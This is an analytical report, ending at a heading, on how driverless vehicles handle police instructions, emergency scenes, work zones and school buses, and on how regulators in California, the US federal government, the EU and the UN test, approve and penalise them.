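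An instruction can also conflict with a physical limit. For example, an officer can lift a ban on lorries, but a lorry may still be too tall for a bridge on the route. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's regulation for vehicles in regular service, requires remote staff to follow first responders' directions when a driverless lorry needs a detour. If the detour conflicts with a limit on height, length or weight, the company must make sure that the lorry can park legally while someone checks whether it can take the route lawfully and safely.

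Finally, the vehicle has to return to the normal rules. The predicate "waved through" should become false when the vehicle has left the junction or the officer gives a different signal, but not merely because the officer is out of sight. Suppose a vehicle is passing the broken-down lorry in the oncoming lane at 15 km/h when a van hides the officer for two seconds, during which the vehicle travels about 8 m. If the permission lapses at once, the ban on crossing the line applies again and the planner may stop the vehicle in the oncoming lane. But if it never lapses, the vehicle may miss a signal to stop that the officer gave from behind the van. A reasonable compromise is that a vehicle that has started the manoeuvre finishes it slowly, ready to stop, while one that has not started waits until it can see the officer again.

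### Impostors and mistaken readings

Officers are rare compared with other pedestrians, so even a good detector will produce many false alarms. Suppose a robotaxi passes 1,000 pedestrians a day and meets an officer directing traffic once every ten days. If the software mistakes one pedestrian in 1,000 for an officer, it will produce ten false alarms for every real officer.

A vehicle that stops for someone without authority usually loses only a little time, but if it drives through a red light on that person's instruction, it breaks the law and may endanger others. It therefore makes sense to accept a "stop" from almost anyone, at least briefly, and to require much stronger evidence before a "go" overrides a traffic light or road marking. A collision check that no instruction can switch off limits the harm from a false "go". A vehicle that is unsure can also start at walking pace, which gives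 a real officer time to correct it.

This caution makes the vehicle easy to stop on purpose. In 2023 activists immobilised automated vehicles by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Someone could also give a false "stop" signal to trap a passenger. After a short wait, the vehicle should therefore contact a remote operator, who can look through the cameras, speak to the person and call the police if necessary.

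### On-board sensors, remote operators and digital closures

An instruction can reach a vehicle through its own sensors, a remote operator, or a digital message telling the company to keep its vehicles out of an area. These channels differ greatly in speed. The last two figures in the table are time limits from California's 2026 rules, and the first figure assumes that the software needs half a second to recognise a gesture.

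| Channel | Time allowed or assumed | Distance travelled at 50 km/h | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board sensors | 0.5 seconds | 7 m | Unusual people, gestures and scenes |
| Remote operator contacted by an official | up to 30 seconds | 417 m | Too few operators when many vehicles need help |
| Digital closure | up to 2 minutes | 1.7 km | Someone at the emergency has to send it |

A vehicle approaching an officer therefore has to recognise the first signal by itself. A remote operator is more useful once the vehicle has stopped, especially if the officer wants it to do something complicated, such as reverse round a fire hose and leave by a side street. A digital closure can keep other vehicles from arriving, but it cannot guide a vehicle already at the scene.

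The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two kinds of remote operator. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or a new goal while the vehicle drives itself. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle and to make it move as an emergency official directs. During a traffic stop, both must obey the officer's commands and may not move the vehicle unless the officer tells them to.

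A remote driver must have held a licence for three years and have a good driving record, whereas a remote assistant needs only a valid licence. According to the State Assembly paper, the department has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, so an assistant may work from another country. An assistant who has never driven in California may not recognise a local uniform or understand what an officer there is likely to want, so the company's training has to cover both.

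Remote help also depends on the connection. California requires companies to have a redundant communications network, monitor the connection continuously, and describe what the vehicle will do if it fails. They must also report the average and longest delays between vehicle and assistant. A one-second delay matters little when an assistant is choosing a route, but a remote driver who brakes one second late at 30 km/h travels 8 m further.

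### Work zones

Temporary signs and cones override the permanent layout, so a vehicle in a work zone cannot rely on its map. Google told a journalist whom Prakken cites that its cars could identify almost all unmapped stop signs and would stay safe if they missed one, because they always monitored traffic and pedestrians. But a car that relies on caution may break the rule against impeding traffic.

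In work zones, the old lane markings often remain visible while a row of cones leads traffic across them. Software that has learned to keep between painted lines has to follow the cones instead. It also has to distinguish a row of cones that closes a lane from a single cone that has fallen off a lorry, which is only an obstacle.

This is harder at high speed. At 108 km/h, a vehicle travels 30 m per second and needs 225 m to stop with gentle braking at 2 m/s². If it recognises that its lane is closed 150 m ahead, it has five seconds to change lanes, about as long as a calm lane change takes. If the next lane is full, it has to brake harder and wait for a gap. If the closure were already marked on its map, the vehicle could change lanes a kilometre earlier.

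California requires companies to have a process for continually updating their maps as roads change, and to consider reliable public information where appropriate. But an updated map won't show a closure that workers set up ten minutes ago and nobody has reported, so the vehicle's sensors still have to detect the cones.

Waymo has had repeated trouble with work zones. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because software faults had led vehicles into freeway construction zones, according to KEIB AM 1150's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026), which cites a report by CNBC. Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. The eight closed-lane incidents that led to one of its November recalls began on 1 October, so either the remedy was incomplete or the later incidents had a different cause.

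### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. The State Assembly paper reports that Waymo's vehicles stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the robotaxis leave the streets. The vehicles completed their trips in the end, and Waymo has since updated their software to help them handle signals without power.

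In California, drivers must treat a junction with dead signals as if it had stop signs on every approach. The rule is simple, but it is hard for software to tell when a signal is dead. The camera may find no lit lamp where the map shows a traffic light, but low sun or a tall lorry could also prevent it from seeing a working signal. A vehicle that wrongly concludes that the signal is dead may stop and then drive through a red light. Other evidence can help, such as dark street lamps, dead signals at neighbouring junctions and the behaviour of cross traffic.

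Having a remote operator confirm each case can fail badly when every vehicle needs help at once. Suppose 300 vehicles are in the affected area, and each drives for two minutes between dark junctions and requests confirmation at every one. If 20 operators need half a minute per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. Each vehicle then gets an answer only every seven and a half minutes, so it drives for two minutes and stands still for five and a half. On an average day the same team would have little to do, since Waymo's operators in California stepped in only about once a minute in the third quarter of 2026.

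Hiring more operators would help, but reducing the number of requests would be cheaper. One confirmation could serve every vehicle at the same junction. If the area has 50 junctions and an operator checks each one every ten minutes, the team receives five requests a minute instead of more than a hundred. Vehicles could also treat a junction as a four-way stop without asking, if the evidence for a power failure is strong enough.

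A digital closure could have stopped new vehicles from entering the area, but vehicles already there would still have had to cross the dark junctions to leave.

California now requires companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several vehicles from the same company stopped together. The definition covers only vehicles that cannot continue and need someone to retrieve or drive them, in person or remotely. A vehicle that waits at a dark junction for 20 minutes and then continues on an assistant's advice arguably does not qualify, so many of the 1,593 stops might not have appeared in these reports.

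### California's rules for emergencies

The rules on emergency contact predate the power cut. In August 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, won permission to run a commercial service round the clock. Within days, its vehicles blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles' only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. Instead, it agreed with Cruise that the company would voluntarily halve its fleet. Public safety officials in San Francisco raised concerns with the legislature, which passed a law in 2024. The department adopted detailed regulations on 28 April 2026, and the duties below apply from 1 July.

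Companies must certify that they meet these duties for driverless vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) fully loaded. They must staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever a vehicle is on a public road, and someone with "situational awareness" of the vehicle must answer within 30 seconds. The vehicle must also have a two-way voice device that lets an official at the scene reach such a person within 30 seconds of asking.

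The person who answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The regulation sets no time limit for moving it, so a company that answers in ten seconds but takes 20 minutes to clear an ambulance's path would still meet the 30-second rule. A company may also fit an override system that lets police and firefighters immobilise or move the vehicle themselves, but must then train them to use it.

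The regulation calls a digital closure an emergency geofencing message. A dispatcher, first responder or police officer identifies a place by its address, junction or coordinates and tells the company how long to keep its vehicles away. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The regulation sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave, which may be impossible in a traffic jam, so Maxwell overstates the requirement in describing it as a duty to clear vehicles from the area within two minutes.

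An earlier draft would have banned automated vehicles from the area until the agency that sent the message let them return. California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026) shows that the department deleted this wording. It did so after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the 2024 law, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. In the adopted version, a closure ends at the time the official gave unless an official extends it. This prevents a forgotten closure from lasting for days. But if a fire burns longer than expected and nobody remembers to extend the closure, robotaxis may start coming back while crews are still at work. A company could reduce this risk by checking with the agency before lifting a closure.

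Officials may send these messages by any commonly available means, and the definition does not specify how a company should verify the sender. Someone posing as a dispatcher could try to clear a district of robotaxis. When an official gives notice that they want to use the system, the company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information, and that would be a good time to agree on a password or a number to call back. Two minutes is little time to verify an unknown sender, so if in doubt, the company should probably obey first and verify afterwards, because it would mostly just lose some rides if the closure were false.

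Companies must also write a first responder interaction plan, which tells emergency crews how to deal with the vehicle. California has required these plans since 2018, but the 2026 rules ask for much more detail. The State Assembly paper lists the main contents:

- where and in what conditions the vehicle operates, and how to recognise it
- the emergency telephone number and how to use the voice link
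- how to approach the vehicle safely and tell whether it is driving itself
- how to immobilise it, if it has an override system, and how to remove it from the road
- where to find its registration, permit and proof of insurance
- how to disconnect its electrical power

A plan is useful only if crews know it beforehand, but a firefighter who meets vehicles from several companies may have to remember a different procedure for each. To help, the Texas A&M Transportation Institute has developed a general guide for first responders and another for recognising automated vehicles. It also identified gaps in knowledge and policy that such guides do not fill.

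The design requirements may face a legal challenge. The federal government regulates vehicle design, so federal law might override a state's requirement for a two-way voice device, according to lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

### The federal warning of July 2026

On 8 July, a week after California's duties took effect, the federal regulator criticised the whole industry in a letter to developers of driverless systems. NHTSA (2026) reported "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, noted that human drivers who impede emergency crews can be fined or jailed.

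Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", which is safety engineers' term for a system that works as designed but cannot cope with a situation it meets. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A developer might leave a rare situation to remote operators, but a fleet that routinely meets emergency scenes needs software that can handle most of them.

The letter addressed all developers, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concluded that it was plainly aimed at Waymo, whose vehicles had been involved in several prominent incidents. NHTSA told the companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately and promised to schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. KEIB AM 1150 reported that companies had to make the necessary changes by the end of July, but the letter sets no such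 deadline. NHTSA also warned that it would continue to use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* noted that it specified no penalties.

The problems continued after the summer, with Waymo's two November recalls and the encounter on I-280. Four months were evidently not enough to fix the problem, but this does not show that the companies ignored the letter, since a software change can take months to develop and test.

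NHTSA is also working on more lasting measures. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the announcement that accompanied the letter, it reported that it had begun drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017 and had started work on national performance standards. American law requires such standards to be objective, which will be difficult for emergency scenes. A test of whether a vehicle obeys an officer would have to specify the officer's uniform, position and gestures, the lighting and the surrounding traffic precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result. A developer could then train its software for that specific officer, so the test would need enough variation to show whether the vehicle also obeys officers it has never seen.

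## Testing whether a vehicle obeys the law

No single test can show that an automated vehicle obeys traffic law. A mathematical proof can cover every case of one rule if its assumptions hold, while a drive through a city tests the whole vehicle, but only in the situations that arise that day. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between coverage and realism, and proposes using each kind of evidence to correct the others.

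### From formulas to public roads

The easiest tests to run check the rules before any vehicle moves. Engineers run each formula on short scenes with known answers and search for rules that contradict each other. These tests can show that a formula matches the lawyers' reading of the statute, but not whether the vehicle will follow the formula.

In simulation, the developer runs the driving software in a virtual world and checks the recorded trace against the rules. Schwammberger and colleagues sort the checks by whether a condition must hold throughout the trace or at, before or after a reference moment. For a left turn in Britain, the reference moment is when the car crosses the end of the side road. At that moment, no pedestrian may be in the road immediately in front of the car. Before it, the car must have been indicating and have stayed behind any cyclist. Even if engineers have proved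 that the software meets each condition separately, a simulation can show whether it meets them all in the same turn.

Randomly chosen scenes seldom expose a violation, so developers use software that searches for one. It varies details such as the speed of an oncoming car or the moment a pedestrian steps out, keeps the variants in which the vehicle came closest to breaking a rule, and varies those again. It cannot try every combination, because ten details with ten values each make ten billion scenes, which would take about 317 years at one second per scene. Schwammberger and colleagues suggest concentrating the search near the limits of what engineers have proved. For example, if a proof of safe following assumes dry-road braking, the search should include slightly wet roads.

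A violation found in this way is a real fault if the simulator is accurate. But finding no violations does not prove that the vehicle always complies. The share of runs with a violation also does not estimate how often the vehicle will break the law on the road, because the software searches for scenarios that cause violations.

Track tests use real brakes, sensors and signs, and let engineers repeat a scene almost exactly. Engineers can also check the simulator's accuracy by running the same scene in it and on the track. However, track tests cover few scenes, and a developer that knows them in advance can tune its software to pass.

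Tests on public roads expose the vehicle to behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. A safety driver usually supervises the first of these tests, and the driver's interventions hide some violations. If the driver brakes before a red light, nobody knows whether the vehicle would have stopped. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the intervention, and should count it as a violation if the simulated vehicle runs the light.

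Most traffic rules don't come up often enough for anyone to measure a low violation rate until a vehicle has been released. By then the public bears the risk, and the measured rate depends on who is watching and what they record.

### Why a violation count needs a denominator

For a rule that applies only in particular situations, violations are better measured per encounter than per kilometre. Suppose two companies' vehicles each drive a million kilometres. Company A's drive mostly on motorways and run 4 of the 100 stop signs they meet, while company B's drive in cities and run 40 of 200,000. B has ten times as many violations per kilometre, but A fails at 4% of stop signs and B at 0.02%. Distance or driving time suits rules that apply continuously, such as speed limits.

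The number of encounters also determines how much a clean record is worth. If a vehicle breaks a rule with probability *p* at each encounter, the chance of *n* encounters without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 encounters. So after about 3,000 clean encounters, an evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000. A handy approximation is that *n* clean encounters put the rate below 3/*n*. A single violation raises the requirement considerably:

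| Rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no violation | Encounters needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and typical of those the vehicle will meet later. Passing the same parked bus 3,000 times on a sunny morning would not meet those conditions. The calculation also assumes that no violation went unnoticed and that the software stayed the same. After an update that could affect the behaviour, the count should in principle restart, although evidence from the old version may still be useful if engineers can show that little has changed.

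### Twenty systems on real roads with virtual traffic

Jian and colleagues used a language model to derive driving requirements from Chinese law, and built a monitor that checks whether a vehicle meets them as it drives. They tried it at a national competition in China on 20 automated driving systems from research institutions. The vehicles drove on real roads among virtual traffic. A device in the boot received the positions of the test vehicle and the virtual road users and flagged violations.

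The team based the 15 scenarios on urban situations where human drivers often break the law. The scenarios combined road markings with other vehicles whose movements were timed to provoke a violation.

In these scenarios, 17 of the 20 systems (85%) crossed lane markings illegally. Some crossed double yellow lines or changed lanes over a solid white line, and others kept straddling a broken line. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, and pedestrians on marked crossings. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems represent other road users only as physical objects to avoid and don't represent who has priority. Poor prediction of when the other road user would arrive could also explain the results.

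The 85% is the share of systems that crossed a line illegally at least once, so it doesn't show how often each system did so. If every scenario offered a chance to cross illegally, a system that took it in only one scenario in eight would have about an 86% chance of crossing at least once in 15 scenarios. The figure is therefore compatible with systems that mostly obeyed the markings, even in scenes designed to make them fail. The rate would presumably be lower on ordinary journeys, where such situations are rarer.

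The systems also came from research teams, so the results cannot be applied to Waymo or Apollo Go. Testers can use virtual traffic to stage a near miss without endangering anyone, but this doesn't test whether a camera would have detected a pedestrian. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, so it is a promising tool for inspectors. A commercial operator could run the same 15 scenarios, though scenarios the developer had not seen would be more informative.

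### The school buses of Austin

The best-documented failure to obey traffic law in regular service involves Waymo vehicles and school buses. The rule that a vehicle must wait until a bus's stop signals end is simple and has few exceptions, so a developer should be able to encode it with little interpretation.

Waymo said in its recall report to NHTSA that the fault came from a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had long designed its vehicles to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes classed a vehicle waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the vehicle drove on to clear the path. In effect, the software ranked the duty not to obstruct the bus above the duty to stay stopped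 for it. Neither duty was new, so testing only the rules Waymo had changed would have missed the fault.

On 22 September a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then turned across the front of the bus and drove down its other side while students were getting off. A media report led NHTSA, the federal regulator, to open a preliminary evaluation, PE25-013, on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA notes that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and considers it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

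The Austin Independent School District had cameras on its buses, but none of its drivers had reported a Waymo vehicle. After the Atlanta case, the district reviewed its video and found violations by Waymo vehicles going back to the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Some of the violations therefore seem to predate the wide release of the faulty software, which suggests that the software was not the only cause.

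Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix on its vehicles in stages from 5 to 17 November. On 5 November it also told the school district, Austin ISD, that updates were in place. The district's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a vehicle drove past the bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon.

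Some of the vehicles may not have received the fix yet, so those five violations alone do not show that it had failed. Waymo refused to suspend service. When it announced a recall in early December, it said it believed the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers at this task, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall report, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It listed 12 citations and no collisions.

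The district also lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a test in early December. Waymo brought two cars and stayed for four hours. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that two or three more violations followed. The earlier calculation shows why even a perfect result would have proved little. If each car approached a bus every three minutes, there would have been 160 encounters, and a clean run would put the violation rate below about 1 in 50. Vehicles that broke the rule once in every 1,500 encounters would have had about a 90% chance of completing the test without a violation. A session like this is useful for collecting data on how buses look and behave, which may have been its purpose.

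### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, nearly two months after the fix, a Waymo vehicle with no passengers correctly stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It then sent a remote operator in Novi, Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The operator answered no, and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not give a probable cause.

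Here the vehicle first responded lawfully, then broke the law after a person answered it. Simulating the driving software alone would not reveal this kind of failure. The test has to include the operators, the images they see and the time they have to reply. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), when the software or a remote operator could decide to proceed past a stopped bus. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered one, the missing figure needed to calculate a violation rate.

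Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, which raises the question of whether Waymo's vehicles were worse than human drivers. The district's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or very roughly 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo accounted for 24 by mid-January, about 0.7% of the half-year total. Whether that is a high rate depends on Waymo's share of the traffic around school buses. Its vehicles did better than average if they made up 2% of that traffic, but considerably worse if they made up 0.2%.

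Travis Pickford, a district police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is slightly unfair statistically, because the same software drives Waymo's whole fleet, which encounters far more school buses in a month than one person does. His complaint about the remedy is still reasonable, because a software company's ability to correct every vehicle at once is an advantage only if the correction works.

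Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calls driving past a loading school bus one of the most clear-cut violations. He argues that the answer depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a developer intends its vehicle to work. On that reasoning, Waymo could have treated the hours when children travel to and from school as outside the domain until it had evidence that the fix worked. Passengers would have lost several hours of service a day, but the district's demand was proportionate to the risk, particularly after the first fix had fallen short.

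### The investigation reopens

In November 2026 the regulator closed PE25-013 and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a completed recall solved the problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

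So the violations did not stop, but the fix may still have made a difference, even if most of them happened after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 25 in the following 30 weeks of school. Most would have happened after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. To judge the fix, the regulator needs the number of encounters in each period and the cause of each later incident.

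Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If its vehicles met, say, 3,000 school buses a week during about 20 school weeks between then and November, a clean record would put the violation rate below 1 in 20,000, which would be a real improvement. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and then an officer who decides to issue it. Many violations may never lead to one, so Waymo's own logs, checked by somebody else, would be better evidence.

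### Tesla's red lights and wrong-way driving

A second federal investigation, PE25-012, concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The legal position is different here because the software only assists a human driver, who is responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened the investigation, lists owners' complaints, crash reports and media reports as the reasons.

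When the regulator opened the investigation in October 2025, it had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). The alleged violations included running red lights and driving against the direction of traffic. In six cases, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle. Some of the reports involved the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. EVMagz reports that the total had risen to 80 by December, with 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media.

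Dividing the eighty reports by the nearly three million vehicles gives a poor estimate of how often the software makes mistakes. Many owners may seldom use it, and most drivers who brake in time at a red light will never file a complaint, so many of the software's mistakes probably go unreported. The reports also cannot show how often an unsupervised version would run a red light, because the supervising driver is there to prevent it. The cluster in Joppa is more useful to engineers, because they can reproduce a fault that recurs at one junction.

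In December, the regulator asked Tesla how its software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. Separately, it is reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, but has not yet decided whether to investigate. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

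### What European and UN approval rules require

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly investigates afterwards. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, sets out the approval process for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

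The regulation requires the driving system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. To show compliance, the manufacturer has to describe the relevant traffic scenarios and explain its safety concept. The authority audits that concept and the company's safety management system. Physical tests then check how the vehicle responds to, for example, changing speed limits, traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and roadworks. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it has to show that its simulator is credible. After approval, the manufacturer has to report on how the vehicles perform in service.

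The regulation sets no maximum violation rate, so a vehicle that obeys every stop sign in the tests has met that part of the requirement, even if the tests included only a handful. The regulation also includes an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the calculation above, confirming that rate through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so the authority has to rely heavily on the audit and the simulations. Evaluators could measure compliance with common traffic rules much more directly, since a city vehicle may encounter 3,000 traffic lights within weeks.

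Approval also does not entitle a company to operate everywhere in the Union, because member states still control traffic on their roads. As adopted, the regulation applies only to small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. In 2025 the Commission announced plans to relax this limit.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, is narrower. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a person remains ready to take over, and it also requires them to comply with local traffic rules. A new UN regulation will cover automated driving generally. Under the draft, the manufacturer must provide a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence for each claim. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, checks the argument and tests the vehicle on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must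 also monitor its vehicles in service and report problems. For traffic law, an evaluator should expect the safety case to list the rules that apply in each country, the tests for each rule and the number of encounters used to calculate each claimed rate.

A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The underlying treaty gives countries six months to object to a new regulation, so this one cannot take effect before about January 2027. In late 2026, a manufacturer seeking approval for a driverless taxi in the EU must still use the 2022 regulation or a national procedure such as Germany's.

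## Who answers to the authorities for a traffic violation

Even an approved and well-tested automated vehicle will sometimes break traffic rules, and the authorities then need someone to hold responsible. This is simple with a human driver. An officer tickets the driver, who pays a fine, collects points and may eventually lose their licence.

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo vehicle make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They pulled it over and found nobody in the driver's seat. Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (2025) quotes the police department as saying that its citation books had no box for "robot". An illegal U-turn is a moving violation, an offence committed by driving rather than parking, and California required officers to ticket a driver or operator for moving violations.

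If the driver's seat is empty, California's Vehicle Code defines the operator as whoever causes the technology to engage. That could mean the company that sent the car or the passenger who pressed the start button, and it would make little sense to fine a passenger for a U-turn. Officers also had to cite a licensed person, and the violation counted against that person's licence, according to a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) quoted in the Los Angeles Times report *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

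### Parking tickets in San Francisco

This problem doesn't arise with parking tickets, because the vehicle's registered owner is liable for them. Parking tickets are also the best available evidence of how a robotaxi company responds to fines.

Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco from January 2025 to 19 July 2026, according to city transport agency data reported in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines up to 17 July came to $957,008, or about $115 per ticket.

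| Period | Tickets | Tickets per week | Vehicles in the Bay Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 | not given |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 | over 800 in August 2025 |
| 1 January to 19 July 2026 | 4,131 | 145 | over 1,200 in September 2026 |

On these figures, each vehicle got a ticket on average about every ten weeks in 2025 and every eight weeks in 2026. The fleet grew by roughly 50% and weekly tickets by 80%, so the larger fleet explains most of the increase, but probably not all. The comparison is rough because the fleet figures are minimums for the whole Bay Area on particular dates, while the tickets are only from San Francisco.

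According to Maxwell, about a quarter of the tickets, 2,038, were for using spaces reserved for particular vehicles such as tour buses. One stretch of kerb near Pier 39 accounted for 577, about one a day. A person ticketed daily at the same kerb would soon park somewhere else. Waymo could presumably have prevented most of the violations there by barring its vehicles from stopping at that kerb.

Waymo told The Washington Times (2025) that most of its parking violations happen after passengers get out. A vehicle typically stops in a restricted zone when the only alternatives are a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination. Some of the tickets therefore result from a decision about which rule or inconvenience matters more, and the city could reduce them by adding more drop-off spots.

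Waymo says it is working on its parking. It pays the fines through a city programme for fleets, and at the 2026 rate the fines come to about $2 per vehicle per day.

### California's notice of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who observes an alleged moving violation by an automated vehicle can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The manufacturer here is the company that equips the vehicle with the driving system, so a notice about one of Waymo's Jaguars goes to Waymo, not Jaguar. The DMV's spokesman said this is because the manufacturer is the one able to correct the vehicle's behaviour.

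The deployment regulation of the California DMV requires the officer to record six things:

- confirmation that the automated technology was engaged
- the alleged violation
- the date
- the time
- the location
- the licence plate number

The first of these is important because a human sometimes drives these vehicles and can then get an ordinary ticket. The officer does not have to describe the traffic, the weather or what other road users did, so if a vehicle crossed a solid line to avoid a cyclist, the DMV may have to learn that from the company. The DMV can require the company to provide video and sensor data, as well as the vehicle's speed and its braking and steering commands.

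The procedure depends on an officer having observed the violation, and it is unclear whether watching a recording later, such as one from Austin's school buses, would count. The law behind San Francisco's speed cameras instead imposes a civil penalty on the registered owner, so a robotaxi company should be liable like any other owner.

If the officer stops the vehicle, the officer leaves the notice where the registration and insurance papers are kept, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The officer may also tell the remote operator that a notice is coming. Without a stop, the officer has 72 hours from the incident to send copies to the manufacturer and the DMV.

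The manufacturer must then submit the notice to the DMV electronically within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review. An officer may do this when the driving presented a clear or potential danger to others, which would cover almost any vehicle that runs a red light in traffic.

### When do the 72 hours begin?

The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, gives the manufacturer 72 hours from "issuance". But California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, counts from "receipt", as does the regulation. The statute lets the DMV set a different timeframe, so counting from receipt is probably valid.

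Suppose an officer stops an empty robotaxi at 9 a.m. on Saturday and leaves a notice in it. The vehicle returns to work, and a technician finds the notice at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the deadline runs from issuance, it is 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If it runs from receipt, and receipt means the moment someone at the company finds the notice, it is 9 a.m. on Thursday. Under the second reading, the deadline for a priority notice would be Tuesday, three days after an officer judged the driving dangerous.

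Neither the memo nor the regulation's section on notices defines "receipt." Receipt could also mean the moment the officer puts the paper in the vehicle, which would make the two deadlines the same. A cautious company would count from that moment, and its remote operator will often know about the notice by then.

A bigger weakness is that after a traffic stop the DMV depends on the manufacturer to pass on a complaint about itself. According to the California State Assembly's background paper, police need not send the department a copy of the notice and have no clear way to check that it arrived. This applies only to notices issued after a stop. The memo warns that a company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked, but the department can't punish a company for withholding a notice it doesn't know about. Requiring officers to send the department a copy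 of every notice would close this gap with little extra work.

### What follows a notice

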